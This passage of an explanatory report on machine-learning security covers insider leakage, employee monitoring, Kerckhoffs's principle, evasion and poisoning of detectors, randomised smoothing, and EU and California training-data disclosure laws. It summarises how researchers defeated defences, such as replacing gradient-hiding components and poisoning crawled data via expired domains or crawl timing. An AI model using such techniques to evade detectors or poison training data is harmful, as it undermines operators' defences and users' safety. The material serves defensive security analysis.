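ETSI requires operators to assess the security of any outside provider they work with, and recommends that they ensure the provider follows the standard. A contract can specify which files a supplier receives, who may open them, how soon the supplier must report a breach and when it must delete its copies. These terms mainly help with careless suppliers. They can't stop a thief, and a penalty paid after a breach doesn't make the information secret again. The simplest protection is to have suppliers hold less information, for example by having contractors work on the developer's own systems.

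ETSI's standard doesn't mention staff who leave. NIST's outline lists no personnel controls, but it assumes the organisation already follows NIST's general security baseline, which includes ending a departing employee's access. Ending that access stops a former employee from downloading anything new and a thief from using a forgotten account.

Controls that limit leakage don't erase what people remember or have already copied. An operator can change passwords, encryption keys and alarm thresholds after someone leaves, but changing a detector's features or a car's camera is much more expensive. Retraining the model makes an old copy less useful. A former employee with last month's parameters might be in a similar position to the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' work, who had a single retrained copy of Gmail's file-type detector, unless the employee also had the training code and could make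 more copies.

Employee monitoring can catch leaks that access rules miss, but it can also lead to false accusations. Suppose 2 of 1,000 employees are leaking information, and a monitoring tool flags half of all leakers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1 leaker and 10 innocent people. Logs also identify only the account used, and someone else may have stolen the login. An alert should therefore prompt an investigation, not serve as proof of guilt.

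Fair treatment requires telling staff in advance what the company monitors, letting them respond to the evidence, and having someone other than their manager decide the outcome. This takes time, though the company can suspend access to the most sensitive files while it investigates. ETSI recommends encouraging employees to report security risks, but harsh monitoring could make them afraid to do so if asking about a weakness makes them look suspicious.

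### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Only the key should be secret, and users should be able to change it easily. Relying on a secret design is unwise because many people have to know the design and replacing it is expensive.

Applied to AI, the principle means that a detector should still work if an attacker knows its features, training data and algorithm. This is difficult because most models have nothing equivalent to a key. NIST points out that modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, but that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

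Keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't protect it the way keeping a key secret protects an encrypted message. An attacker can often fool a model by using a surrogate that only roughly resembles it, whereas someone who guesses all but one digit of an encryption key still can't read the message. Google added something closer to a real key when it scrambled the input to Gmail's file-type detector, but an attacker without the key still sometimes succeeded.

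The failure of past defences against evasion supports Kerckhoffs's principle. NIST describes how researchers got past 10 methods of detecting altered inputs in one study, and 13 other defences in another, by designing attacks for each. Some defences hid the model's gradient, and attackers got around this by replacing the part that hid it with a smooth approximation. The defences had seemed strong because their designers had tested them only against weaker attacks.

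A few defences make no use of secrecy at all. In randomised smoothing, the operator adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class appears with probability at least $p$ (more than half), then no change to the input shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, although the operator can only estimate $p$ from samples.

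Smoothing reduces accuracy, and the operator has to run the model many times for each input. NIST notes that smoothing usually gives a guarantee for only some inputs. The guarantee covers only small changes, but someone disguising a PDF can add as much hidden text as they like.

### Openness as a way to find faults

Supporters of openness also argue that outsiders find problems that developers miss. For example, Šrndić and Laskov used PDFrate's published design to show that its "vaccination" defence was weak, and Carlini and colleagues used published lists of web addresses to find the problem of expired domains.

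But an outsider's discovery helps only if the operator can act on it. Although a software company can often fix a bug within days, a model's weakness may come from its training data or the features it uses, and an attacker can exploit it until the operator finds a way to rebuild the model. Publishing full details before then could do more harm than good.

Operators can get some of the benefits of openness without publishing everything. ETSI requires them to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills. Operators can give these testers the features, parameters and thresholds under a confidentiality agreement. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to run this kind of worst-case test. Outside researchers may still find things that a few paid testers would not, and a company can ignore a confidential report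 more easily than a public one.

### What secrecy can still do

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, operators shouldn't depend on keeping a design secret, but they don't have to publish it. In several of the experiments, withholding information made attacks much less successful, most clearly when StingRay's attacker didn't know most of the Android malware detector's features.

Secrecy can be short-lived protection. Liang and colleagues recovered most of the features of Chrome's phishing filter within hours. How long a secret protects a system depends on how long it takes to discover and how often the operator changes it. If an attacker needs 6 days to work out a setting that changes every 30 days, the attacker can use it for up to 24 days. Changing the setting every 5 days would make it out of date before the attacker had worked it out.

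This works only if the change forces the attacker to start again. Changing the encryption key that protects Gmail's detector should do so, but changing which parts of a file the detector reads might not, because an attacker can prepare for the likely positions in advance.

Secrecy also makes outside testing harder and can hide weaknesses from the operator's own engineers. Worse, managers may put off fixing a known weakness because they think no attacker will find it. A sensible approach is to test the system as if its design had leaked, but still keep the details secret. If the system fails, secrecy may still help while the operator works on a fix, provided everyone involved understands that secrecy is only a temporary protection.

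### Laws that require disclosure

AI developers can't keep everything about their training data secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the official template, developers list the main public datasets and the websites they scraped the most data from, and give less detail about private sources. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

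California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds of data they contain, when the developer collected them and whether it processed them. Unlike the EU law, the California law applies only to generative systems, but it includes those that aren't general-purpose.

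The two laws treat trade secrets differently. Under the AI Act, summaries should be broad rather than technically detailed, to take account of the need to protect trade secrets. AB 2013 exempts certain uses, such as security and national defence, but has no general exemption for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

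Such a summary seems to help an attacker only a little. The largest websites are the least likely to let their domains expire, so a list of them is much less useful than the full list of addresses that Carlini and colleagues used. A poisoner who posts comments would gain more from knowing which pages pass the developer's filters, but neither law requires that much detail. The laws also don't require developers to publish the individual training files, and having those files helped the attackers of PDFrate at the stricter cut-off.

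Collection dates could be more sensitive. A single past date is of little use to an attacker because the developer has already copied the website, but a series of dates might show when the developer usually returns. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the schedule. Nobody seems to have measured whether attacks succeed more often after a developer publishes such a summary.
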